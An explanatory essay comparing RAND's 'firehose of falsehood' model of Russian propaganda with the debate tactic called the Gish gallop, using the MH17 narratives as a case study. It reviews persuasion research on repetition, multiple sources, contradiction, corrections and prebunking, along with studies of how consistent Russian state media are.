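# The "firehose of falsehood" propaganda model and the Gish gallop

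## What is the firehose of falsehood, and how far is it a Gish gallop?

The firehose of falsehood is propaganda that is high-volume and multichannel, rapid and repetitive, and not committed to truth or consistency. The term comes from *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a 2016 paper by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation. The Gish gallop is an older term, from public debates about evolution, for making so many weak claims so quickly that an opponent cannot answer them all in the time available. Commentators often treat the two as one tactic, and both do exploit the fact that a false claim usually takes less time and effort to make than to refute. But the Gish gallop is used against an opponent in a timed debate, while a propagandist usually has no opponent present and no time limit.

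### The RAND paper

Paul and Matthews trace the Russian approach to the 2008 incursion into Georgia, "if not before". In their view it was fully visible during the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and Russia kept using it to support the conflicts in Ukraine and Syria, and against NATO members. Soviet propagandists had also used obfuscation and tried to get people to serve Moscow's interests without realising it. The internet, social media and a looser news business, part professional and part amateur, gave their successors many more ways to reach people.

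The paper is part of RAND's Perspectives series of short, peer-reviewed pieces on current policy questions. Paul and Matthews took their examples mostly from press reports and paired them with a "concise, but not exhaustive" review of research on persuasion. They did not run an experiment or measure any audience. They wanted to understand why Russia seemed to be having some success while ignoring the advice in Western government and defence manuals to be truthful, be credible and avoid self-contradiction. They identified four features of the Russian approach and asked how each might help.

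The propaganda is high-volume and multichannel. RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly known as Russia Today, had a budget of more than $300 million a year and put out programmes in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and several Eastern European languages. Dozens of other news sites carried similar material while hiding or playing down their link to Russia. Paid trolls also posted comments under false identities around the clock, each with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters per 12-hour shift.

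That quota comes from one man, Marat Burkhard, a St Petersburg blogger who spent two months at the "troll factory" on Savushkina Street. He described the work in *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, an interview with the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The quota works out at about one comment every five minutes, or 2,700 a shift for twenty people. Burkhard's department wrote for the forums of Russian town websites, in teams of three. One member played the "villain", who criticised the authorities, and the other two argued back, one with a picture and one with a link. Each team did this on about 35 forums a day. Burkhard doubted that real people read any of it. Other departments handled Ukraine and English-language sites such as CNN and the BBC, but he never worked in them, so the paper's figure for Russian trolls in general comes from a domestic operation.

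Paul and Matthews give several reasons why a high volume of messages might work. The flood uses up the audience's attention and drowns out competing accounts, and more channels reach more people. They also cite the multiple-source effect, the finding that arguments can be more persuasive when they appear to come from several independent sources.

Russian propaganda is also rapid, continuous and repetitive. Outlets that do not check facts can publish first, and Russian outlets often carried the first "news" of an event, sometimes one that had not happened. They also revived old stories. In January 2016 the newsletter *Weekly Disinformation Review* reported several debunked stories circulating again, including claims that the Polish president wanted Ukraine to hand back formerly Polish territory and that Islamic State fighters were joining the Ukrainian side. Another story, that the EU planned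 to deny visas to young Ukrainian men, appeared so often in Ukraine's own media that the Ukrainian general staff posted a rebuttal.

The paper's third feature is the lack of any commitment to objective reality. Paul and Matthews note that Russian propaganda often contains a good deal of truth, but some of it is entirely invented. On 11 September 2014, dozens of Twitter accounts posing as ordinary Americans began posting about a chemical plant explosion in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, that never happened. The journalist Adrian Chen, who investigated the hoax for the *New York Times Magazine*, said in an interview carried by WUTC (2015) that the accounts aimed hundreds of tweets at reporters, politicians and media outlets. According to a passage of Chen's article reproduced by OODA Loop (2015), the hoaxers also built working copies of the websites of Louisiana television stations and newspapers,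 made a YouTube video, cited the video in a Wikipedia page about the disaster, and texted residents of the parish.

Propagandists invent sources as well as events. RT reported that the blogger Eliot Higgins had found evidence blaming Syrian rebels for the chemical attacks of 21 August 2013, although he had concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The British journalist Edward Lucas discovered a book on sale in Russia, *How the West Lost to Putin*, that carried his name and contained opinions he did not hold.

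### Inconsistency and Flight MH17

The last feature departs furthest from the usual advice. Different Russian outlets gave different accounts of the same event, and a single outlet or official would replace a failed account with another. Vladimir Putin denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian and later admitted that they were. The paper's other example is the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which it covers in only a couple of sentences. The case deserves more because investigators and journalists have documented it unusually well.

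On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the airliner, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed rebels. All 298 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board concluded 15 months later that the weapon was a Buk, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths and for the further suffering its continued denials had caused the families (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025).

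The explanations from the Russian side began within a day. Aric Toler, writing for the investigative website Bellingcat, tracked them in official statements and state media until the end of 2017, and the BBC's *Conspiracy Files* and RFE/RL's *MH17 Downing* collected others. The table lists some of them.

| Date | Who | Account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2014 | Igor Strelkov, rebel commander | The bodies were "not fresh"; the people had died days earlier | RFE/RL |
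| 19 July 2014 | Deputy defence minister | A Spanish air traffic controller called Carlos saw two Ukrainian fighters near the airliner | Toler |
| 21 July 2014 | Ministry of Defence | Ukraine diverted the flight; a Ukrainian aircraft was close by; a Ukrainian Buk launcher stood near the village of Zaroshchenske | Toler |
| 21 July 2014 | Ambassador to Malaysia | A Ukrainian crew may have been aiming at Putin's plane | Toler |
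| November 2014 | Channel One television | A satellite photograph shows a MiG-29 fighter firing at the airliner | BBC |
| December 2014 | *Komsomolskaya Pravda* newspaper | A secret witness says Captain Vladislav Voloshin shot it down from an Su-25 jet | BBC |
| September 2016 | Ministry of Defence | Newly found radar data show no Ukrainian aircraft | Toler |
| 2017 | State media and ministries | A Ukrainian Buk did it | Toler |

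The table leaves out the oddest broadcast because it gave three explanations and so doesn't fit in one row. On 19 July 2015 the state news programme *Vesti* ran an 11-minute segment arguing that a Ukrainian Buk had brought the airliner down. Nine minutes in, it switched to the claim about Voloshin and the Su-25, then immediately cited a blogger who thought Ukraine had used an Israeli air-to-air missile. Toler found no attempt to reconcile the three.

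Within a week of the crash, Inquirer News' *Russians fed conspiracy theories on Ukraine crash* (2014) observed that the explanations varied wildly but all blamed Ukraine. They disagreed about the weapon and the motive, but the shared culprit makes them less self-defeating than they look. A viewer who remembered only that there were many reasons to suspect Ukraine had absorbed the message. The multiple-source effect also depends on different arguments leading to the same conclusion.

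Paul has given two reasons for putting out so many explanations. In RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016), Paul and the former US ambassador William Courtney argued that the aim is to find out which claims various audiences will accept. At a talk described in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul also spoke of a "chaff cloud" of explanations, after the metal strips that aircraft release to confuse radar. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, similarly told the BBC that the purpose was to raise smoke and persuade people that there was no truth to find. The *Vesti* segment seems to fit this aim of confusing people. The later record looks more like trial and error, since by 2017 Russian officials and state media had settled on the Ukrainian Buk and quietly dropped the fighter jet. Toler shows that they dropped the jet, but not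 whether the audience's reaction played a part. All these interpretations infer a purpose from what went on air.

### What the paper recommends

Paul and Matthews were "not optimistic" about answering this kind of propaganda claim by claim, partly because they read the psychology as showing that retractions seldom work. They made five suggestions:

1. Do not expect to beat the firehose of falsehood with "the squirt gun of truth". Where a refutation is necessary, repeat it and supply an alternative account of what happened.
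2. Put "raincoats" on the audience. Get accurate information out first, and show people how propagandists try to manipulate them. (Researchers now call this prebunking.)
3. Work against the effect the propaganda is meant to have. If the aim is to weaken support for NATO, build support for NATO.
4. Compete, by putting out more persuasive information of one's own.
5. Turn down the flow, by means that run from enforcing the terms of service of internet companies to jamming and cyber operations in wartime.

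### The Gish gallop

The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish Gallop" when she headed the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) tried to dissuade scientists from debating creationists, above all Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research. Gish had by then debated "far over 300 times", according to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994). Scott used the term for a debate format as much as for a habit of speech. In that format, the creationist may speak for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption. In a shorter definition that NCSE quoted in 2023, Scott described a speaker who pours out information, "accurate or not", that the opponent has no chance of refuting in the time available. A gallop can therefore contain true statements, as Russian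 propaganda does.

In Scott's example of the difficulty, a creationist says in a single sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. To answer, the scientist has to explain that Gould was writing about how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a scientific claim does not become true because a famous person makes it. Few in the audience know enough biology to follow this quickly, and meanwhile the creationist has moved on to radiometric dating. This is the refutation asymmetry, the fact that a false claim usually takes less time and effort to make than to refute.

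Suppose a claim in a debate takes 10 seconds to make and 2 minutes to refute (these figures are invented), and each side has a ten-minute turn. The galloper can make 60 claims and the opponent can rebut 5, which leaves 55 unanswered. Giving both sides more time does not help. With 45 minutes each, the galloper can make 270 claims and the opponent can answer about 22. In general, if a claim takes *c* seconds to make and *r* seconds to refute, a turn of *T* seconds holds *T*/*c* claims and *T*/*r* rebuttals, so the opponent can answer a share *c*/*r* of the claims, however long the turn is. In this example, the share is one in twelve.

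The unanswered claims matter because the audience has heard them. Scott called the result the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. People think that the creationist may have been wrong about radiometric dating, but wonder why the scientist said nothing about polonium halos. Scott proposed limiting each exchange to one agreed topic. The creationist would speak for ten minutes, the scientist would reply for five, and the creationist would have two more to finish before they swapped roles. If each refutation takes two minutes, a five-minute reply covers only two claims, so the format relies mostly on the narrow topic to keep claims from going unanswered. Scott reports that the Institute for Creation Research refused every offer of this format. Scott was happy to meet creationists on radio and television, where it was possible to interrupt.

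This is testimony from someone with long experience of such debates. However, churches sent buses, and Scott says most of the audience already supported the creationist. The admirers who gathered around Gish afterwards are therefore weak evidence that the Gish gallop changes minds.

### How the two compare

Paul and Matthews never mention the Gish gallop, but other writers have connected it to the firehose of falsehood. One of the clearest statements of the connection is The NESS's *How to Combat Firehosing* (2019), a post on a sceptics' blog prompted by a *Guardian* article on "firehosing" by the anti-vaccine movement. It treats the underlying strategy as identical, except that a gallop usually takes place in a single encounter, while firehosing goes on over time and in many places. *How to Counter the Gish Gallop*, on the blog kottke.org, makes no such distinction and uses "Gish Gallop"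 as the name for flooding the zone with a firehose of incorrect information.

Commentators mixed the two terms further after the June 2024 presidential debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The historian Heather Cox Richardson (2024), in *June 27, 2024*, called Trump's performance a Gish gallop, and a reader's letter, The News-Gazette's *Trump 'Masters Gish Gallop' In Debate* (2024), described it as both a gallop and "a veritable firehose". Gallop is the better word, because Trump was one speaker facing one opponent under a time limit, and a CNN fact-checker needed almost three minutes of fast talking just to list the false claims. Richardson thought that muting the microphone of whoever was not speaking had made the tactic more effective, since Biden had a stretch of time to fill and no chance to break in. This fits what Scott had found on radio thirty years earlier.

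An opinion article on the same debate, Scientific American's *Trump's 'Gish Gallop' Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024), also accuses Trump of flooding the zone with falsehoods. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon made that phrase famous as a way of dealing with the press, but it now more often describes a government that announces orders and policies faster than journalists and opponents can keep up. The orders are real, so there may be nothing in them to refute, but they exhaust the public's attention.

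The blog post is right that the gallop and the firehose share volume, speed and claims that take little effort to make. MH17 illustrates the last of these. The newspaper's witness accused Voloshin in a few sentences. To check the story, the BBC tracked the pilot down at a guarded airbase in southern Ukraine. Its reporters also had to establish that an Su-25 can reach the airliner's altitude only without its weapons, flies more slowly than a Boeing 777, and carries small missiles that could not have done the damage investigators found. To check the Ministry of Defence's satellite pictures, Bellingcat bought a commercial image taken at almost the same time, and a team in California ran the ministry's versions through software that detects alterations.

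The first difference is who is speaking. A debate audience hears all sixty claims from one person, and anyone who distrusts that person can discount them all. Russian propagandists spread their claims over broadcasters, proxy sites and invented members of the public, so that the claims seem to come from unconnected people. Burkhard's team also supplied its own critic, which no debater can do.

Contradiction is also riskier when there is only one speaker. If a galloper blamed a fighter jet and then a ground-launched missile in the same speech, the opponent could discredit both claims in one sentence. *Vesti* broadcast a speech like this in 2015, but a news programme does not have to give an opponent time to reply. Paul and Matthews argue that contradictions between channels, or between different people on one channel, do little harm, but say it is unclear how contradictions affect a single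 prominent figure such as Putin. The same uncertainty applies to a debater, who is also a single speaker.

The two techniques differ in their use of repetition. Repeating a claim within one debate wastes ten seconds that could have gone to a new one. Gish did repeat the same material from debate to debate, and Trott calls the presentation formulaic, but he had a new audience each time. Propagandists deliberately repeat themselves to the same people. Paul and Matthews expect them to benefit from the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after meeting it before.

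A Gish gallop also depends on a time limit. The philosopher Robert Talisse, quoted by Raw Story, says its point is to "paralyze and immobilize" the opponent, and it succeeds when time runs out and the opponent looks beaten. The investigators who examined Russian claims about MH17 were much better placed than Gish's opponents in this respect. They worked in parallel in several countries for years and answered the main claims, and their refutations can be reused whenever the same stories come back. Their difficulty was getting attention. The audience in a debate hall can't avoid hearing the rebuttal, but someone who saw Channel One's satellite photograph in November 2014 may never have come across the articles exposing it as a fake, and had no list of unanswered points to keep in mind.

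The remedies therefore differ too. Scott could propose new rules because debate organisers control the event. No moderator can hold RT, a hundred anonymous accounts and the Russian Ministry of Defence to one topic for ten minutes, and The NESS can only ask editors and journalists to do part of a moderator's job. One piece of advice applies to both. Richardson recommends telling the audience what a galloper is doing, and Paul and Matthews recommend much the same for propaganda.

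## Does the psychology the paper cites support it?

The research supports Paul and Matthews's claims about repetition well, their claims about volume only under certain conditions, and their claims about inconsistency poorly. Experiments, mostly published after their paper, suggest they were also too pessimistic about corrections. Nearly all of this research tests one influence at a time on people who read or hear a short message, often about a university exam or a consumer product. Propaganda about a war reaches people over years and competes with other news, so even the solid findings may not fully apply to it.

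### More sources and more arguments

For the multiple-source effect, Paul and Matthews rely on two papers by the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, published in 1981 and 1987. Pettit-O'Malley and Bozman summarise this work in *Friendly-Contention Ads Using Multiple Endorsers*. In one experiment, students considered a proposal that final-year students should sit a comprehensive exam. Three fellow students each gave a different reason for it: better education, a more prestigious university and higher-paying jobs for graduates. Several sources with several arguments changed more minds than one source with several arguments or several sources with one argument. The audience thought harder about arguments from several people, and because the arguments were good, the extra thought made them more persuasive.

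Harkins and Petty found the reverse with weak arguments, which provoked more objections and less agreement when they came from several sources. Moore and Reardon found the same reversal with advertisements in 1987. But an argument only has to look strong to the person hearing it, so a propagandist can still benefit from using several sources even if the claims would fail under scrutiny. Channel One's satellite photograph of a fighter firing at MH17 looked like strong evidence to anyone who did not know it was fake.

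Distraction is a bigger problem for the paper's argument. The 1981 study that Paul and Matthews cite was designed to test the effect of distraction, and the advantage of having several sources disappeared when the audience was distracted. Elsewhere they argue that high volume works by using up people's attention. If so, it would also remove the expected benefit of extra sources.

The effect also depends on the sources seeming independent. Harkins and Petty found in 1987 that several sources prompted extra thought only when the audience believed they were independent or had different perspectives. This gives Russian propagandists a good reason to hide their links to proxy sites and paid commenters. Pettit-O'Malley and Bozman describe a 1994 advertising study by Moore, Mowen and Reardon in which several endorsers produced more favourable attitudes when the audience thought they were unpaid,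 but payment made no difference when there was only one endorser. Exposing a troll factory's payments to its commenters could therefore make them less persuasive.

However, people do not always notice when sources depend on one another. In 2019 Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil showed participants newspaper articles about the future of the Japanese economy. Several articles that all quoted the same economist were about as convincing as several that each quoted a different one. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues found in 2022 that people gave more weight to independent sources once the experimenters made it clear that the underlying data were independent, which few readers of a news feed are told.

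The number of arguments can matter as well as the number of sources. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a 1984 experiment by Petty and John Cacioppo in which people who relied on mental shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. The topic was again the comprehensive exam. Among students whom the exam would not affect, nine arguments worked better than three even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam paid attention to quality, so additional arguments helped only when they were strong.

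An earlier experiment had a different result for inattentive people. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to likability and ignored the number of arguments. Inattentive people may therefore go by the number of arguments or by whether they like the speaker.

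Paul and Matthews also cite Joseph Alba and Howard Marmorstein, who showed in 1987 that consumers sometimes choose a brand by counting its advantages, with little regard to how important each one is. That finding, like Petty and Cacioppo's, applies to people who are not thinking hard, whereas the multiple-source effect depends on people thinking hard. A propagandist might benefit from both across a mixed audience, but can hardly get both from the same viewer at the same time. The paper lists the findings together without mentioning this difference, and concludes that, other things being equal, greater volume and more sources persuade more.

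Weak arguments can also make the strong ones presented with them less persuasive. Friedrich (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, varied the number of weak arguments, the number of strong arguments and how much the exam they concerned mattered to the reader. Adding weak arguments reduced attitude change, because readers combined their unfavourable reactions with their favourable ones. The few earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, later explored the mechanism.

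Schulz's *Does less persuade more?* (2024), a conference abstract, sets out three ways people might combine arguments. Suppose a strong argument is worth 8 points and a weak one 2 (invented numbers). If people add, the pair is worth 10. If they average, it is worth 5, less than the strong argument alone. If the strong argument absorbs the weak one, the pair is still worth 8. Averaging would hurt a propagandist who mixes one good argument with many bad ones, but it would have little effect on a Gish gallop made entirely of weak claims, since sixty claims worth 2 points each still average 2.

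### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is the best-supported part of the paper's psychology. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, often trivia, and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the research in 2010 and found that people rated the old statements as truer by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. This is a moderate effect on a rating scale, not a measure of how many people came to believe the statements.

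Repeating a claim more often makes it seem truer, but with sharply diminishing returns. In 2021 Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, and the second exposure made the most difference. On a logarithmic curve, every tripling adds the same amount, so going from nine exposures to 27 adds only as much as going from one to three, and a propagandist would gain more by reaching someone new than by repeating a story to someone who has already heard it nine times.

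Researchers have disagreed about whether repetition makes people more likely to believe absurd claims. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand reported in 2018 that it raised belief in false news headlines but not in statements such as the Earth being a perfect square. The following year, Lisa Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found an effect across the whole range of plausibility. They explained the difference by arguing that small shifts in belief are hard to detect when almost everyone rates a statement at the bottom of the scale. In 2022, Doris Lacassagne, Jérémy Béna and Olivier Corneille reported a small average increase in belief after showing people highly implausible statements five times and using a 100-point scale. Most Russian stories about MH17 were far more plausible than a square Earth, so a limit that applied only to absurd claims would not have protected their audience.

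Roggeveen and Johar set out to test two competing explanations for why repetition works. The first is that a repeated statement feels familiar, and people take that feeling as a sign of truth. The second is that people assume they heard the statement from several different sources. Earlier research supports the familiarity explanation more strongly. If people also imagine extra sources, a propagandist could get some of the benefit of the multiple-source effect through repetition, without running more channels.

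Familiarity can also make people less critical. *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, reports two experiments. In the first, people new to a message responded differently to strong and weak arguments, but people who had already met its content elsewhere did not. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, by Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, reports three more studies, in which people saw arguments once or twice. Repetition made both strong and weak arguments more persuasive to people who gave the content little thought. This is more useful to a propagandist with weak material than the multiple-source effect, which weak material can reverse.

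The communication researcher Thomas Koch has found that when people see repetition as an attempt to persuade them, they trust the source less and find its message less credible.

### Contradiction

The paper's claims about inconsistency have the weakest support, and Paul and Matthews concede part of the case against them. They cite a 2004 paper by René Ziegler and colleagues for the finding that inconsistent messages from one source can damage persuasion when people scrutinise them. They argue that audiences can still overlook contradictions "under certain circumstances", but those conditions are hard to meet.

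The paper's main evidence here is a 2013 article by Taly Reich and Zakary Tormala, who studied sources that reverse their own opinion. A reversal can make the new message more persuasive if the audience thinks there was a good reason for it, such as new information or further thought. The Russian Ministry of Defence appeared to meet this condition in 2016, when it changed its account of MH17 and pointed to newly found radar data. Putin's reversal on the soldiers in Crimea did not meet it, because he had known who they were from the start and his admission could only show that the denial had been false. *Vesti* gave no reason for moving through three explanations in one broadcast.

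Paul and Matthews also cite work by Derek Rucker, Petty and Pablo Briñol, who found that people hold an opinion with more confidence when its source seems to have considered both sides. Considering an objection is different from asserting two incompatible things.

The paper's remaining argument is that the advantage of multiple sources can make up for the loss of credibility. The cited experiments are a poor match for this argument because Harkins and Petty's speakers never contradicted one another. A comprehensive exam can improve education, raise a university's prestige and lead to better-paid jobs all at once, whereas conflicting accounts of an airliner being shot down by a fighter jet or from the ground cannot both be true.

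Pettit-O'Malley and Bozman came closer to the right test in a study of cake mix advertisements. Forty-seven women at college, all regular bakers, rated several brands and two weeks later watched a television programme that included advertisements. Twenty of them saw one woman say that a cake was both light and moist. The other 27 saw a family argue about whether its best quality was lightness or moistness, two qualities that seemed hard to combine. Liking for the brand rose from 3.9 to 6.3 on a nine-point scale after the family argument, but only from 4.1 to 4.2 after the single speaker. Viewers of the argument also became more willing to believe that a cake could be both.

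This resembles the MH17 stories in that people who disagreed about the reason all recommended the same brand. But the study was small and compared only one advertisement of each kind, so the family scene may just have been more entertaining. Viewers could also resolve the mild contradiction by deciding that the cake had both qualities.

The evidence that people can believe flatly incompatible explanations is weaker than it first appeared. In 2012 Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton found that people who more strongly believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death also more strongly believed that someone had murdered her. This suggested that a general distrust of official accounts could lead people to believe contradictory stories. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found in 2023 that the correlation came largely from people who rejected both theories, and that few people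 believed both. A propagandist may still gain if different people each accept a different story, or if everyone gives up on finding the answer, but these effects differ from the persuasion that most of the cited studies measured.

Very few experiments combine all four features of the firehose. In *The Firehose of Falsehood*, a 2020 undergraduate thesis at Drew University, Wagenknechtová noted that there was little or no research on how disregard for truth and consistency affects propaganda. For the thesis, 377 online participants read an invented story in which Donald Trump, Barack Obama or one of two lesser-known members of Congress made false claims about statehood for Guam, and fact-checkers corrected them. Participants then rated how legitimate the politician and the fact-checkers seemed. The versions differed in the politician's power and party, but the volume, repetition and consistency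 of the claims stayed the same, so the experiment cannot show what any of the four features adds or whether they reinforce one another.

### Memory and corrections

Paul and Matthews argue that audiences accept more falsehoods over time because they forget where a claim came from or that they once rejected it. This is the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source gains influence as people forget the source. The effect is real but depends on the conditions. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the experiments in 2004 and found that it was strongest when the arguments were good, the audience was able and willing to think about them, and people learned that the source was unreliable only after receiving the message.

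In three experiments, Albarracín and Kumkale (2016) found that the sleeper effect depends on what people pay attention to. The classic effect appeared with strong arguments when people had concentrated on the message. When they had concentrated on the communicator, weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time instead. The classic effect therefore fits a well-argued article that a reader later traces to a Russian proxy site much better than a feeble story on a channel with RT's logo in the corner. It doesn't apply to people who never suspected the source, because they had no distrust to forget.

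The evidence is stronger for the continued influence effect, in which misinformation still shapes people's reasoning after a correction. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet was empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the reports gave arson as a replacement cause. Paul and Matthews recommend offering a replacement explanation, and the MH17 investigators could do this because they had established which weapon brought the airliner down.

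But an effect that persists after a correction may still be much smaller than before. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy pooled 65 studies in 2018 and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief in misinformation, with a correlation of 0.35. In 2020 Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies to measure how much influence misinformation kept after a correction, and found that it kept some, with a correlation of only about 0.05. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's judgement that retractions and refutations are "seldom effective".

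In a study published in 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested real fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to the misinformation raised them by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Porter and Wood had earlier tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign that corrections backfire by strengthening the false belief.

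Some of the paper's pessimism is still justified. John Carey and colleagues found in 2022 that fact-checks about COVID-19 lowered false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the benefit faded within weeks and did not build up with repeated exposure. Participants in all these experiments also saw the correction because a researcher showed it to them, which seldom happens outside a study.

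### Prebunking and answering the technique

Paul and Matthews thought that prebunking was "perhaps more effective" than correcting people afterwards. In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues found the opposite, at least for specific news headlines. They labelled the headlines as true or false before, while or after people read them. A week later, labels shown after reading had reduced mistakes by about 25 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for labels shown during reading and 6 per cent for those shown before.

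Teaching people to recognise manipulation has held up better. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made five short videos, each about one manipulation technique, and reported in 2022 that viewers became better at recognising it. One covered incoherence, the use of arguments that cannot all be true, which roughly describes the MH17 stories. When the researchers ran two of the other videos as advertisements on YouTube, recognition of the techniques improved by about 5 per cent within a day. The gain is modest, but such videos are cheap to show to millions of people.

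In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of prebunking games and concluded that players had become more suspicious of all news, true and false alike. This objection is important because some observers think Russia wants roughly that, a population that trusts nothing. However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, covering 33 experiments and about 37,000 people, found that prebunking helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. The effect wears off. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported the same year that this happens mainly because people forget the lesson, and that a reminder helps restore the effect.

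The same idea can work in the middle of an argument. In 2019 Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six experiments with 1,773 people, who followed a discussion in which someone argued against vaccination. In some versions an advocate of vaccination answered with facts, and in others the advocate named the opponent's technique. If the opponent demanded a completely safe vaccine, for example, the advocate could point out that no medicine is completely safe. The discussion damaged people's attitudes to vaccination most when nobody answered. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and using both worked no better than one.

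In the invented debate described earlier, the galloper made 60 claims in ten minutes and the opponent had time to rebut five. If the 60 claims rely on only five techniques, and each technique takes two minutes to expose, the opponent can respond to every claim by exposing the techniques. The opponents of vaccination in these experiments made only a few claims, though, so it is uncertain how well the method would work against 60. A listener worried about a particular claim, such as the one about polonium halos, may also still want a specific answer to it.

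## Does Russian propaganda fit the model, and does it change minds?

Russian propaganda is as plentiful and repetitive as Paul and Matthews described, but more consistent than their examples suggest. Researchers have found little sign that Russia's covert social media campaigns change opinions abroad. They have found better evidence that television can sway people who already sympathise with Russia, and that invented stories can change what people talk about. Inside Russia, state media seem to keep the trust of government supporters largely by telling them what they already believe.

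Paul and Matthews did not measure any audience, so they could not have established any of this. Their examples came mostly from press reports, and journalists tend to report the most striking inventions and contradictions. These examples show that Russian outlets sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often they do.

### How consistent is the output?

Researchers who have counted themes across many articles describe a steadier output. *A Few Observations About State-Centric Online Propaganda* (Ruohonen, 2021) examined examples of pro-Kremlin propaganda that an EU-affiliated task force had collected between 2015 and early 2021. The themes mostly followed Russia's wars and other conflict zones, as state propaganda traditionally does, but conspiracy theories of all kinds also appeared often. *Happenstance* (2022) tracked ten Russian state-media websites from January to early April 2022.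 All ten ran articles about biological laboratories and pathogens, a story the US State Department denied and the *New York Times* debunked. They published 200 such articles in total, with between five and 44 on each site.

Outlets can cover the same subject and still disagree about it, so comparing what they tell different audiences is more useful. Makeev, Alley and Bastos (2026), in *Selling War at Home and Abroad*, compared RT, which broadcasts to foreigners, with RIA Novosti, the most cited news source inside Russia. Margarita Simonyan is editor-in-chief of both. They collected 56,772 articles from RT and 403,339 from RIA Novosti, published between February 2022 and July 2023. RIA Novosti averaged more than 700 articles a day, which supports what Paul and Matthews wrote about volume.

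RIA Novosti and RT covered the invasion differently from the first day. Both reported Putin's speech announcing it, but only RIA Novosti quoted the passage in which he called war with Ukrainian nationalists over Crimea inevitable. The table gives the share of each outlet's articles that mentioned each of four subjects.

| Subject | RIA Novosti (for Russians) | RT (for foreigners) |
|---|---|---|
| Putin | 73% in the first months, then a steep fall | Much less at first; from late 2022, as often as RIA Novosti or more |
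| NATO | About 5% for most of the war | Over 30% in the first months, later about 20% |
| Ukrainian shelling | At least 20% throughout | About 10% by July 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very little; none from May to July 2022 | Usually 4–5%, nearly 10% in October 2022 |

Makeev and colleagues conclude that many apparent contradictions come from addressing two audiences. Russians read that the war was a vital struggle against a dangerous enemy but was under control, while foreigners read that it was a local conflict that NATO had provoked and that might turn nuclear if their governments got involved. Someone who reads both versions will find them incoherent, but few people regularly read both outlets. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers selected RIA Novosti's articles by a tag for the "special military operation" and RT's by broader tags such as "Russia" and "Ukraine".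 Differences in emphasis are also milder than the conflicting stories about MH17, which could not all be true.

Both outlets also pasted identical background paragraphs into many articles. Between late April and late August 2022, RIA Novosti ran the same paragraph in 68 articles, saying that Russia had taken the Kherson region and was restoring its trade with Crimea. After the attack on the Crimean Bridge that October, both outlets switched to paragraphs presenting Russian missile strikes as retaliation for it. Makeev and colleagues see this as a sign of state-approved wording on sensitive subjects. The repetition also suggests that someone in charge cared about consistency.

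In *Firehose of (useless) propaganda*, Alyukov, Kunilovskaya and Semenov applied Paul and Matthews's model to about 18,000 Russian television messages about the war from February to July 2022. Mentions of "denazification" and "demilitarisation", two of Putin's stated aims, surged after the invasion, dropped two weeks later and had almost vanished by June. References to protecting Donbas residents and the Russian language stayed steady. Few people had known about Putin's plans, so the Kremlin's media advisers had no time to test its justifications in advance.

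Alyukov and colleagues also describe how contradictions can arise without planning. Kremlin officials meet the heads of the main channels every week and issue written guidance on what to cover, but they cannot supervise thousands of journalists and rely on them to improvise within the official line. In 2014, state media showed phone footage of Russian soldiers in Crimea while the Kremlin was still denying that they were there. Some of the inconsistency that Paul and Matthews tried to explain may therefore result from poor coordination.

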